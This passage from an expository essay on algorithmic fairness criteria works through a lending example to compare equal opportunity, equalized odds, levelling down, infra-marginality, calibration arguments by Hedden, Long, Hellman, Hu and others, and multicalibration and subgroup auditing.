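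For equal opportunity, the third step is to choose one true positive rate for both groups and find the lowest-cost cutoff in each group that achieves it. The total cost is a convex function of the chosen rate, so it has a single valley and a computer can find the lowest point quickly. In the example, the best common rate is 71%. The lender keeps group B's cutoff, and in group A it approves everyone who scores 0.9 and a random 62 of the 300 people who score 0.6. It has to choose at random only because so many applicants share a score. When scores vary continuously, one fixed cutoff per group is enough.

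Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both rates have to match, so the lender needs a pair of rates that is achievable in both groups. The most profitable such pair is group B's current one, a false positive rate of 29% and a true positive rate of 71%. But the score works better in group A, which could have a true positive rate of 74% at the same false positive rate. To bring that down to 71%, the lender has to make deliberately worse decisions in group A. It can do this by approving everyone who scores 0.9, 16% of those who score 0.6 and 14% of those who score 0.3. It then turns away 252 people who each have a 60% chance of repaying and lends to 28 who each have a 30% chance. Hardt and colleagues admit that a rule of this kind "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

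The procedure uses only aggregate statistics, and it adds little expected loss if the original score was good. Hardt and colleagues prove that this extra loss, compared with the best possible rule that meets the criterion, is at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the largest difference between the error rates of the lender's score and those of an ideal score at any cutoff. But the procedure requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which US credit rules generally forbid for race and sex. Hardt and colleagues regard it as a last resort for when better features and more data are out of reach.

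Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that uses only groups, outcomes and scores. In one hypothetical world, an applicant's financial activity is a genuine sign of whether they will repay, and the languages they speak at home indicate only their group. The most accurate score uses both, so it marks people down for their group, which looks like profiling. In another world, repayment depends on wealth alone, and the most accurate score uses only wealth. Hardt and colleagues choose numbers that make the statistics for groups, outcomes and scores identical in the two worlds. Both scores violate equalized odds, and any other test of this type would also give the same result for both, so an auditor has to know what the features mean to tell the two cases apart.

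### Levelling down and what it costs

Levelling down makes groups equal by treating the better-off group worse without helping the other. The formulas allow it, and it is the cheapest way for the lender to comply. The table gives the lender's best options, starting from its profit of 680.

| Rule | Approved (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
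| One cutoff at 0.5 | 80% / 50% | 91% / 71% | 55% / 29% | 680 |
| Four-fifths ratio, fewer loans in A | 62.5% / 50% | 76% / 71% | 32% / 29% | 645 |
| Parity, fewer loans in A | 50% / 50% | 65% / 71% | 16% / 29% | 620 |
| Parity, more loans in B | 80% / 80% | 91% / 88% | 55% / 71% | 560 |
| Equal opportunity, fewer loans in A | 56% / 50% | 71% / 71% | 24% / 29% | 632 |
| Equal opportunity, more loans in B | 80% / 85% | 91% / 91% | 55% / 79% | 539 |
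| Equalized odds, worse decisions in A | 58% / 50% | 71% / 71% | 29% / 29% | 618 |
| Equalized odds, everyone approved | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 400 |

To reach parity as cheaply as possible, the lender refuses all 300 applicants in group A who score 0.6, of whom 180 would have repaid. To reach equal opportunity, it refuses about 238 of them, of whom 143 would have repaid. In both cases, no additional applicants in group B get loans, because refusing an applicant who scores 0.6 forgoes an expected gain of 0.2, while approving one who scores 0.3 brings an expected loss of 0.4.

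Levelling up costs the lender more. For parity, it would approve 300 people in group B who score 0.3, at a cost of 120 instead of 60. For equal opportunity, it would approve 352 of them, at a cost of 141 instead of 48. About 246 of those 352 would default, so it is unclear whether the policy would help them. To meet equalized odds without lowering anyone's chances in group A, the lender would have to approve everybody, because the score is less informative in group B.

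Levelling down is a danger mainly where refusing one person frees nothing for anyone else, so how much occurs depends on whether the lender has a fixed number of loans to give. If it could fund only 1,000, it would choose the 700 people at 0.9 and any 300 of the 600 people at 0.6, and it would earn 620 whichever 300 it chose. Giving all 300 of those loans to group B achieves parity without reducing the lender's earnings, and every loan that group A forgoes goes to somebody in group B.

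Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible decision rule for a given set of features and ask which ones benefit the decision-maker most at each level of fairness. They prove that, for any single fairness measure in a broad class, the best rules set a separate cutoff on the probability of success for each group. In the example, the best rules for narrowing the gap in selection rates refuse more and more of group A's applicants at 0.6, and each percentage point costs the lender 2. The theorem covers statistical parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, which combines two measures.

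The class includes measures other than equality, and some never reward levelling down. Under a maximin measure, a rule is fairer when the worst-off group does better. Refusing people in group A leaves group B at 50%, so it reduces profit without making the rule fairer. The lender can raise its fairness score only by lending more in group B, at a cost of 4 per percentage point. A prioritarian measure, which counts everyone's benefit but gives extra weight to the disadvantaged, also never rewards levelling down.

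Measures that require equality can have worse results than the lender's example suggests. Wilms and Heitz simulate a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not. The provider gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, and the aim is to equalise the average benefit between two groups. To close the gap with the smallest loss relative to its preferred rule, the provider first treats everyone in the better-off group, including people whom the treatment will probably harm. It then starts withholding treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to benefit.

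Removing the protected attribute doesn't prevent group-specific cutoffs either. Wilms and Heitz examined an earlier algorithm that trades accuracy against equal selection rates, using old US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm had no access to the protected attribute. When set to reduce the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, it still behaved as if it had a lower cutoff for one group than for the other, because the remaining features revealed each person's group. They ask how a law that treats explicit group cutoffs as discrimination should treat a model that learns to make the same decisions without them.

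Hardt and colleagues accept the drawbacks for a different reason. They argue that their criteria move the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can improve the model. Suppose the lender could buy data that split the 500 people in group B who score 0.3 into 100 who should score 0.9 and 400 who should score 0.15. Without a fairness requirement, the data would be worth 80 to the lender. Under equal opportunity they would be worth 121, because the lender could also restore loans to about 203 people in group A. The requirement therefore gives the lender a stronger incentive to improve its predictions. Until it does, though, much of the burden falls on reliable applicants in group A, who, like those in group B, can't improve the model.

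Using American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues found that parity was by far the most costly of the three conditions. In the lender's example, by contrast, equalized odds costs slightly more than parity. The order depends on how scores are distributed in each group, so a ranking from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

### Infra-marginality and the single-cutoff rule

The lender treats applicants with the same score alike, regardless of group. Its error rates still differ between the groups because they average over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it. In group B, 150 of the 510 reliable applicants score only 0.3, compared with 60 of 690 in group A. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A gap in average rates need not mean that the decision-maker treats the groups differently at the margin, where the decision could have gone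 either way.

The averages can change even when the lender's decisions about earlier applicants stay the same. If another 1,000 people from group B applied, all with scores of 0.9, the lender would approve them all and 900 would repay. Group B's true positive rate would rise from 71% to 89%, almost level with group A's.

The alternative is to use a single cutoff for everyone. Sharad Goel, who wrote *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) with Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, defends this approach in the abstract of a talk posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He argues that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. He warns that requiring equal error rates can hurt the groups it is meant to protect, and acknowledges that his rule does not suit every case.

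Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the general form of the calculation behind the lender's cutoff. Let TP, FP, TN and FN be the values of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. A decision-maker who maximises expected value should act when the probability of the target exceeds

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

With the lender's stakes, this gives 1/2. Under the formula, the cutoffs should differ between groups if errors do more damage in one group than in another. Long thinks this may be true of pretrial detention, since there is reason to believe that detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. The reason for a different cutoff would then be the harm that detention does, not a gap in error rates.

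The choice of whose gains and losses to count matters as much, and the cutoff of 1/2 reflects only the lender's. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticises most definitions of algorithmic fairness for encoding the decision-maker's interests in this way and treating bias as a departure from profit maximisation. He would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. If loans benefited applicants much more than they benefited the bank, a public lender that counted applicants' welfare would set a lower cutoff, still the same for everybody, and more people in group B would qualify.

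### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long goes further than the single-cutoff rule requires and argues that false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. He is responding to the dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica relied on unequal false positive rates, but he begins with the example of a guide who must keep people over six feet tall out of a cave and can judge their height only from the length of their stride. A given stride length indicates the same chance of being too tall in men and in women. Men are taller on average, so more of them have long strides and fewer of them are short enough for the cave. The guide might wrongly exclude 20 of 100 eligible women (20%) and 40 of 80 eligible men (50%). To equalise these false positive rates, the guide would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

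Long's central argument is that nobody can complain of unfairness over a gap in error rates unless it gives someone a reason to prefer belonging to the other group. In his example, a teacher grades papers A or B in two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. A grade of B is therefore wrong 20% of the time in both sections, but 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in section 2, complains that his section was treated unfairly. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B is just as likely to be wrong there.

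The grading in this example may be unfair to section 2. The teacher's A grades are correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 but only 6 of 10 in section 2. The teacher correctly grades 80% of the papers that deserve a B in both sections, but misjudges papers that deserve an A four times as often in section 2. A rubric that ignored the sections would produce this pattern only through bad luck or because the good papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline. If neither was the case, Filbert's paper would probably have done better in section 1, and he does have a reason to prefer that section.

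The lender's figures illustrate Long's point without this flaw, because the scores are accurate at every level in both groups. Somebody in group B who scores 0.3 and would have repaid is unlucky. The lender would also have refused them if they had been in group A with the same score.

Long's other main argument is that requiring equal false positive rates leads to absurd recommendations. Black defendants in the COMPAS data had a higher base rate of rearrest, and so a higher false positive rate. If a city used the same risk scores to give money to people likely to be rearrested, equalising the rates would mean setting a higher bar for Black defendants and denying them money that white defendants at equal risk would get. In bail, the same adjustment would mean detaining fewer Black defendants, which many people favour on other grounds. Long suspects that this coincidence explains much of the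 criterion's appeal.

He also tries to explain why the criterion seems so natural. Suppose the guide knew for certain that 150 people were short enough for the cave but had only 120 places. A fair lottery would give everyone the same 20% chance of exclusion, and one that gave men a higher chance would plainly be unjust. Equal false positive rates look like the fair lottery, but the guide in the original case does not know who is short enough and can only respond to the evidence about each person.

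Long accepts that the rates can still matter. If many people in a neighbourhood are already jailed unnecessarily, each further mistake may do more damage, which would justify a higher bar for detention. Unequal rates can also be a symptom of inaccurate scores or a deeper inequality.

### Hellman on unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives more weight to unequal error rates. She begins with how institutions weigh their mistakes. Criminal courts follow Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security, by contrast, searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. A court that applied Blackstone's ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would be discriminating. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate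 to the false negative rate in each group, and calls equal ratios error ratio parity.

The lender's false positive rate in group A is 55%, more than six times its false negative rate of 9%. In group B, both rates are about 29%. The lender appears to give group A, but not group B, the benefit of the doubt.

Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, nearly all of them should go free, and the ratio of errors would be very different from Blackstone's even if the court weighed evidence in the same way. Because the ratio depends on who is in the group as well as on how the institution treats them, she does not claim that unequal ratios are themselves unfair.

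Hellman claims instead that unequal error rates create a duty to investigate. One reason is that the data may be wrong, especially for groups with a history of mistreatment, for example when arrests are used to measure crime. Better data cost money, and she considers the gap in error rates a reason for spending it. Another reason is that even accurate data may reflect a past injustice, and using them can add to the harm. If Black pupils left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving early predicts reoffending, a court that uses schooling to assess risk puts them at a further disadvantage because of what others did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

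Long could accept nearly all of this, since he too treats unequal rates as a possible symptom. He and Hellman differ on what the gap in errors adds once an auditor knows that base rates differ. In the lender's case, the difference between base rates of 69% and 51% already needs explaining. Hellman answers that the error ratios show how that difference affects people, which makes it more important to get the data right. This gives the lender a reason to investigate more carefully, but not to move a cutoff before investigating.

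Her own remedies leave the cutoffs unchanged. An institution can make its mistakes less harmful, for instance by offering high-risk defendants help instead of jailing them. It can also make fewer mistakes, and she would let a model use race to determine which other features to rely on. Unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, and a model that ignores race cannot learn the difference. She does not accept that benefits to other members of a group can cancel unfairness to the people whom a model scores. If an exam wrongly fails well-prepared men, it is unfair to them even if other men, who never took it, now face less competition for jobs.

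Hardt and colleagues had already described their criteria as ways of finding possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher likewise blames the main difficulties with statistical criteria on the habit of treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions.

### Equal chances for equally qualified people

A stronger defence of equalized odds keeps it as a requirement of fairness but changes what it compares. In lending, the usual version measures how often decisions were correct among everyone who repaid, however likely each person was to repay. The revised version requires the procedure to give two people who are in fact equally qualified the same chance of a correct decision, whatever their groups. When qualification is a matter of degree, such as the real risk of default, two people who both repay may not be equally qualified.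 A gap in error rates that arises only because one group has more high-risk people therefore does not violate the revised version, which removes the infra-marginality objection.

Accurate scores can still fail the revised condition. Of the 500 people in group B who score 0.3, 100 might really have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 400 a 15% chance. The average is 30%, so the score is accurate for the 500 as a set. But the lender refuses all 100 of the excellent risks, while in group A it approves everyone with a 90% chance of repaying, if each person who scores 0.9 there really has that chance. Those 100 applicants do have a reason to wish they belonged to group A, if the lender's evidence about them would have been as good there, so Long's argument does not apply to them.

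Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* shows how easily selection rates can differ between groups without prejudice. In its example, two groups of candidates, Presties and Normies, have the same spread of qualifications, but the selector's information about Normies is twice as noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points instead of 5. A rational selector gives noisier information less weight, so estimates for Normies stay closer to the average and fewer Normies rank at the top. When the selector admits ten candidates, the typical class has eight Presties, and Presties are in the majority 84% of the time.

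Evidence tends to be noisier for people on the margins of society, who often have thinner files and show signs of unreliability, such as unstable work, even when they are perfectly reliable. This is why the revised condition matters morally, but it also makes the condition hard to apply. The lender's records show who repaid but not each person's real chance of repaying, so an auditor cannot use them to confirm that equally qualified people had equal chances of getting a loan. Changing the cutoff for group B would not identify the 100 good risks among the 500 either, because the lender sees the same score for all of them. The lender would have to collect better evidence about the people it now refuses, or lend to some of them and see who repays.

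## Calibration, or scores that mean the same in every group

Calibration conditions require that people with the same score repay their loans equally often in every group. A loan officer who reads a score of 0.6 needs to know whether this is true.

### Conditions that start from the score

With *S* for the score, calibration within groups requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*, for every score *s*.

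The lender's scores satisfy this exactly. A weaker version drops the last "= *s*". If the lender subtracted 0.2 from every score, 60% of the people in each group who then scored 0.4 would repay, so the scores would meet the weaker version but not the full one. Fleisher prefers the weaker version because he finds it implausible that fairness requires a score to match a probability.

Predictive parity applies to decisions instead of scores. It requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group:

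P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B).

The lender fails this test because, of the people it approves, 630 of 800 repay in group A (79%) and 360 of 500 in group B (72%). The scores are equally accurate in both groups, but people who score 0.9 make up 62.5% of approved applicants in group A and only 40% in group B. Requiring equal repayment rates could hurt group B. To raise that group's rate to 79%, the lender would approve all 200 people who score 0.9 but only 120 of the 300 who score 0.6, while still approving everyone who scores 0.6 in group A.

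The usual argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. Fleisher imagines a college that scores applicants from 1 to 10, where 70% of men with a 7 graduate but only 60% of women with a 7 do. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, made a similar argument for its tool, since Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. But Fleisher notes that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores even when calibration isn't a goal, so some researchers doubt that calibration helps to detect bias.

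### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. He describes a plainly fair predictor and checks which criteria it violates, because a single fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

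In his example, each person in a population receives a biased coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Every coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses only the label, which is the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do better.

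Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the first 12 coins and 1 of the other 8 land heads, and in room B the numbers are 6 and 4. The base rate is therefore 10 in 20 in both rooms, yet the predictor's results differ on every other measure:

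| Measure that a criterion requires to be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
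| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria and satisfies only calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict, which is another case of infra-marginality. Hedden stresses the equal base rates because much of the earlier discussion had treated unequal ones as the underlying cause of the difficulties.

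He then extends the argument to real behaviour. Suppose somebody sorted loan applicants into two rooms at random. A calibrated model might violate the ten criteria when the rooms are compared, but it would not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. With thousands of applicants, however, random sorting would make the rooms nearly identical, so any gaps on those criteria would be tiny. A large gap between large groups must have a cause other than chance, and the coin example cannot show whether that cause is unfair.

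Hedden asks only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, and he separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. He admits that the rooms in his example are unlike races, which have been the basis of historical oppression and which affect the features a model uses. He also accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness. When a fair predictor contributes to an unjust result, he thinks the best remedy may be something other than changing the predictor, such as using different cutoffs for different groups or paying reparations.

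Hedden favors calibration because using a score that indicated different probabilities in different groups would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is sufficient, since fairness may also require a model to ignore protected attributes and their proxies. These two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and each in room B a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that used the room could then be calibrated. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but a US lender generally cannot do so for race or sex.

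### Coins, people and evidence

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, who accept that Hedden's example is valid but doubt that it matters for machine learning. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a lender has to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from other people's records. Hertweck and her co-authors argue that predictions of this second kind may have to meet fairness requirements that predictions about the coins do not, so the ten criteria could still be necessary for some of these predictions.

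Fleisher answers by changing the example so that a factory makes coins in runs, and all the coins in a run have the same bias. The labels now come from past tosses of other coins in the same run, and the predictions are used to distribute scarce goods that society has decided to allot by lottery. The predictor relies on data about other coins, but it still seems fair, and the gaps remain.

This shows that using data about others does not by itself make the ten criteria necessary. But the example works only because every coin in a run has the same bias. A lender does not know that people who share a score all have the same risk. The 500 applicants in group B at 0.3 might include 100 who are very likely to repay, and somebody chose the features that put them in the same "run". Hertweck's reply therefore still gives a reason to examine how the lender groups people, but it does not prove that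 any of the ten criteria is required.

Fleisher thinks all these criteria provide evidence about fairness. He compares them to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which count against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves or use somebody else's weapon. An auditor should first work out what results a fair system would produce in the given setting, then compare them with the actual results. Suppose two groups with different repayment rates use a tool that tells consumers how likely they are to repay a loan. A fair version should be calibrated, so its error rates should differ between the groups. A gap in false positive rates would then be no evidence of unfairness, but a failure of calibration would be. In pretrial detention, Fleisher considers it more important who is jailed unnecessarily, so he thinks the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates may outweigh its calibration.

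He also warns against what he calls news management, which means changing the evidence of a problem without changing the problem itself. Raising white defendants' risk scores until the false positive rates matched would remove the sign of a problem but change nothing for Black defendants.

This account explains why the gap in the coin example is harmless while a similar gap elsewhere may not be. But it doesn't give a fixed ranking of the criteria. Two auditors who disagree about what makes a bail system fair will draw different conclusions from the same figures.

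### Eva's base rate tracking

Hedden's list leaves out a criterion that the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. Under base rate tracking, as Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, restates it, the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates:

E[*S* | *G* = A] − E[*S* | *G* = B] = P(*Y* = 1 | *G* = A) − P(*Y* = 1 | *G* = B),

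where E stands for an average. The lender complies, since its average scores are 0.69 and 0.51, the same as the base rates. The idea resembles the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, but it compares groups and so avoids the need for a similarity metric between individuals. It would condemn a pretrial tool that predicted reoffending about as often for women as for men when women in fact reoffend much less.

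Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, because calibrated scores in each group average to that group's base rate. Base rate tracking does not imply calibration. If the lender added 0.1 to every score, the averages would rise to 0.79 and 0.61 and would still be 18 points apart, but every score would be 0.1 too high. Eva leaves open whether to compare groups by subtraction or by division. The inflated scores satisfy base rate tracking if groups are compared by subtraction, but not if they are compared by division.

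*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) reproduces Eva's example against requiring calibration. A model gives drivers with good credit an accident risk score of 5% and those with bad credit a score of 10%. Young drivers have a true risk of 3.75% whatever their credit. Old drivers have a true risk of 2.5% if their credit is good and 5% if it is bad. Compared with young drivers, the model treats old drivers too harshly at a score of 5% and too leniently at 10%. If the four combinations of age and credit are equally common, these differences cancel out, and Eva concludes that the model is fair to both age groups.

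Hu is not persuaded, with good reason. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit, and the model divides young drivers by a feature unrelated to their risk. Averages can hide much worse problems. The lender could randomly shuffle the scores among group B's applicants, so that a 0.9 no longer meant anything, and the average would still be 0.51. Eva offers base rate tracking as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, but an auditor who relied on it alone would miss all these problems.

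### Whether fairness requires calibration

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which involves treating someone worse because of their group, through a kind of act that tends to leave that group worse off.

In the first case, Ann and Bob choose films using a score that they treat as their chance of enjoying each film. A film they like is worth 1 and a film they dislike is worth −1, so they should watch whenever the chance is above 0.5, just as the lender should lend. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches some films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy, and men in general end up worse off than women.

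Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose the system's only mistake is recommending bad films, and it does so equally often for men and women. If a bad recommendation has a 10% chance of pleasing a man and a 40% chance of pleasing a woman, men lose an average of 0.8 from each one and women lose 0.2.

In their second case, a judge sees only whether a model labels a prisoner "high risk" or "low risk". The model uses different cutoffs for men and women to make the error rates equal, so "high risk" indicates a different probability for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each harmless person kept in prison. They conclude that men and women suffer equally and that the judge does not discriminate.

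That conclusion holds only among harmless people. If 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men would not reoffend, the same 20% error rate for both groups keeps 16 women and 10 men in prison unnecessarily, so the women are worse off across all prisoners. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other fairness requirements.

Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, is harder to dismiss. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex. It approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. So 84% of the approved men are qualified, but only 27% of the approved women are.

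If calibration were necessary for fairness, the men could complain of bias even though changing an applicant's sex would never change the committee's verdict. They could still complain if the committee gave every man five extra points, as long as "qualified" remained a more reliable verdict for men. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this implausible. He also sees no reason why the same verdicts should become unfair when a computer produces them. He concludes that miscalibration need not be unfair when it reflects a difference in base rates.

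Fleisher adds a case in which a city gives every house the highest score for lead paint removal, because missing one could poison a child and the work is comparatively cheap. Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often, so the same score corresponds to a different probability of lead for each race, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

In the judge, hiring and lead paint cases, the "score" is really a decision or a recommendation. Calibration for a yes-or-no verdict includes predictive parity, which Hedden already rejects. Ann and Bob, by contrast, rely on the film score as a probability. The case that fairness requires calibration is therefore much stronger when people act on a score as an estimate than when a label merely records what somebody decided. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a manager who saw only the committee's verdicts and knew these percentages would have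 a reason to prefer the men. This is the danger in Fleisher's college example.

### Calibrated scores that exclude a whole group

Even where fairness does require calibration, a lender can use calibrated scores and still treat people badly. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1.5. The expected gain from lending to someone who repays with probability *p* is 2.5*p* − 1.5, so the lender approves applicants who score above 0.6. Now suppose it replaces every applicant's score with the base rate of their group, which Stewart and colleagues also use as an example of perfect calibration. Everyone in group A scores 0.69 and 69% of them repay, while everyone in group B scores 0.51 and 51% would repay. The lender then approves everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B.

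The lender approves everyone in group A, including 200 people with a 30% chance of repaying. It refuses everyone in group B, including the group's 200 safest applicants, who have a 90% chance. The lender's profit is 225, but would be 525 if it used the detailed scores.

The lender could also blur the scores in group B alone. If group A kept its scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the lender would approve 800 people in group A and still nobody in group B. Calibration would hold in both groups, and the profit would be 375. A lender that wants more profit has a reason not to do this deliberately, but a lender that has never collected detailed data on group B may do it without noticing.

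A more realistic version, which Fleisher takes from Eva, involves redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. A bank bases its scores on postcodes alone to keep out Black applicants, most of whom live in poorer areas. Within each postcode, Black and white borrowers default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. To detect the scheme, the auditor would have to ask what else the bank knew, or could easily have learned, about the people it refused.

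### One person, many groups

Hu mainly objects to the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. A person belongs to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated in some of them can be badly wrong in others. In Hu's example, everyone receives a risk score of 8 out of 10. The table shows how many of them have the target outcome. Each combination of race, age and sex contains the same number of people.

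| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. It is not calibrated by sex, because the averages are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her estimated probability is 80% if we class her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we class her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Calibration by race does not determine which figure is right for her.

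Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has troubled probability theorists since the nineteenth century. Hu argues that anyone who says a score means the same for Emily as for a Black man assumes that race is the right class for both of them. Race would be the right class only if no further fact about either person, such as a disability, could change a reasonable estimate.

Requiring calibration in every possible group does not help, because only a perfect predictor could satisfy it. For any other predictor, one can define a group of just the people it gets wrong. In the lender's case, 60 people in group A score 0.3 and would repay. If those 60 are treated as a group, their repayment rate is 100%, whereas a calibrated score of 0.3 would mean 30%.

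Hu adds that calibration cannot guarantee what an individual score means if nobody knows the right class for each person. Anyone who does know, and has the figures for each class, can look up the probability directly, so calibration adds nothing.

A defender of calibration could claim only that scores mean the same on average for women as for men. Hu considers this a much weaker guarantee, and of little comfort to a woman whose own score is wrong. The objection also applies to base rate tracking if that condition is supposed to protect individuals. Hu leaves open that calibration may be useful for finding other kinds of unfairness.

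### Multicalibration

Computer scientists have a partial answer, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list, where the groups may overlap. The list can include women, 20-year-olds, white women aged 20, or any other set of people that a rule can pick out from the recorded features. For a tolerance α, the condition is

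|E[*Y* − *S* | *S* = *s*, person in *C*]| ≤ α, for every group *C* on the list and every score *s*.

In words, among the members of a group who share a score, the average outcome may differ from that score by at most α. The condition usually leaves out sets that are too small to measure. An algorithm can turn any existing score into a multicalibrated one:

1. Divide the people in each group on the list according to their current scores.
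2. Look for a large enough set whose average outcome differs from its score by more than α.
3. Move the score of everyone in that set to the set's average outcome.
4. Repeat until no such set remains.

We can apply this to Hu's example by treating the score of 8 as 0.8 and setting α at 0.05. If the list contains the two races, the two ages and the two sexes, the algorithm finds that the outcome rate is 12.5 points above the score for men and 12.5 points below it for women. It moves the men to 0.925 and the women to 0.675. Among people who now share a score, no race or age group's rate is more than 2.5 points off, so the algorithm stops. If the list also contains the eight combinations in the table, the algorithm makes six more changes. Emily's score stays at 0.675 because 70% of the people in her combination have the outcome, which is within the tolerance.

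The process always ends. Moving a set's score to its average outcome lowers the mean squared error, the average of (*Y* − *S*)² over everyone, by the set's share of the population times the square of the gap between them. If the algorithm ignores sets with less than 1% of the population and α is 0.05, every change lowers the error by more than 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 40,000 changes. Each change makes the scores more accurate overall, so multicalibration does not require worse predictions.

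It also limits the trick of scoring everyone at the base rate. If the list includes a group defined by the records that identify group B's 200 safest borrowers, a score of 0.51 for them fails, because 90% of them repay. But in Hu's example the method gives men and women different scores because of their sex, which a US lender generally may not do.

### Subgroups that audits miss

Checking every subgroup quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 complete combinations, or 59,049 groups if a group may leave some features unspecified. The lender has only 2,000 applicants, about two for each complete combination. Auditing race and sex separately is easy, but it would clear the lender that approved only Black women and white men. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu studied this problem in 2018 under the name "fairness gerrymandering".

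Auditors can search for a badly treated subgroup instead of testing each one. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, *Y* − *S*, from people's features. If the second model succeeds, the people for whom it predicts large errors form a miscalibrated group. The same search can carry out the second step of the multicalibration algorithm. Kearns and his co-authors proved that auditing for equal selection rates or equal false positive rates across many subgroups is as hard as a learning problem that has no known fast solution in the worst case. In practice, auditors use ordinary learning methods, which often find such groups but cannot guarantee that none remain.

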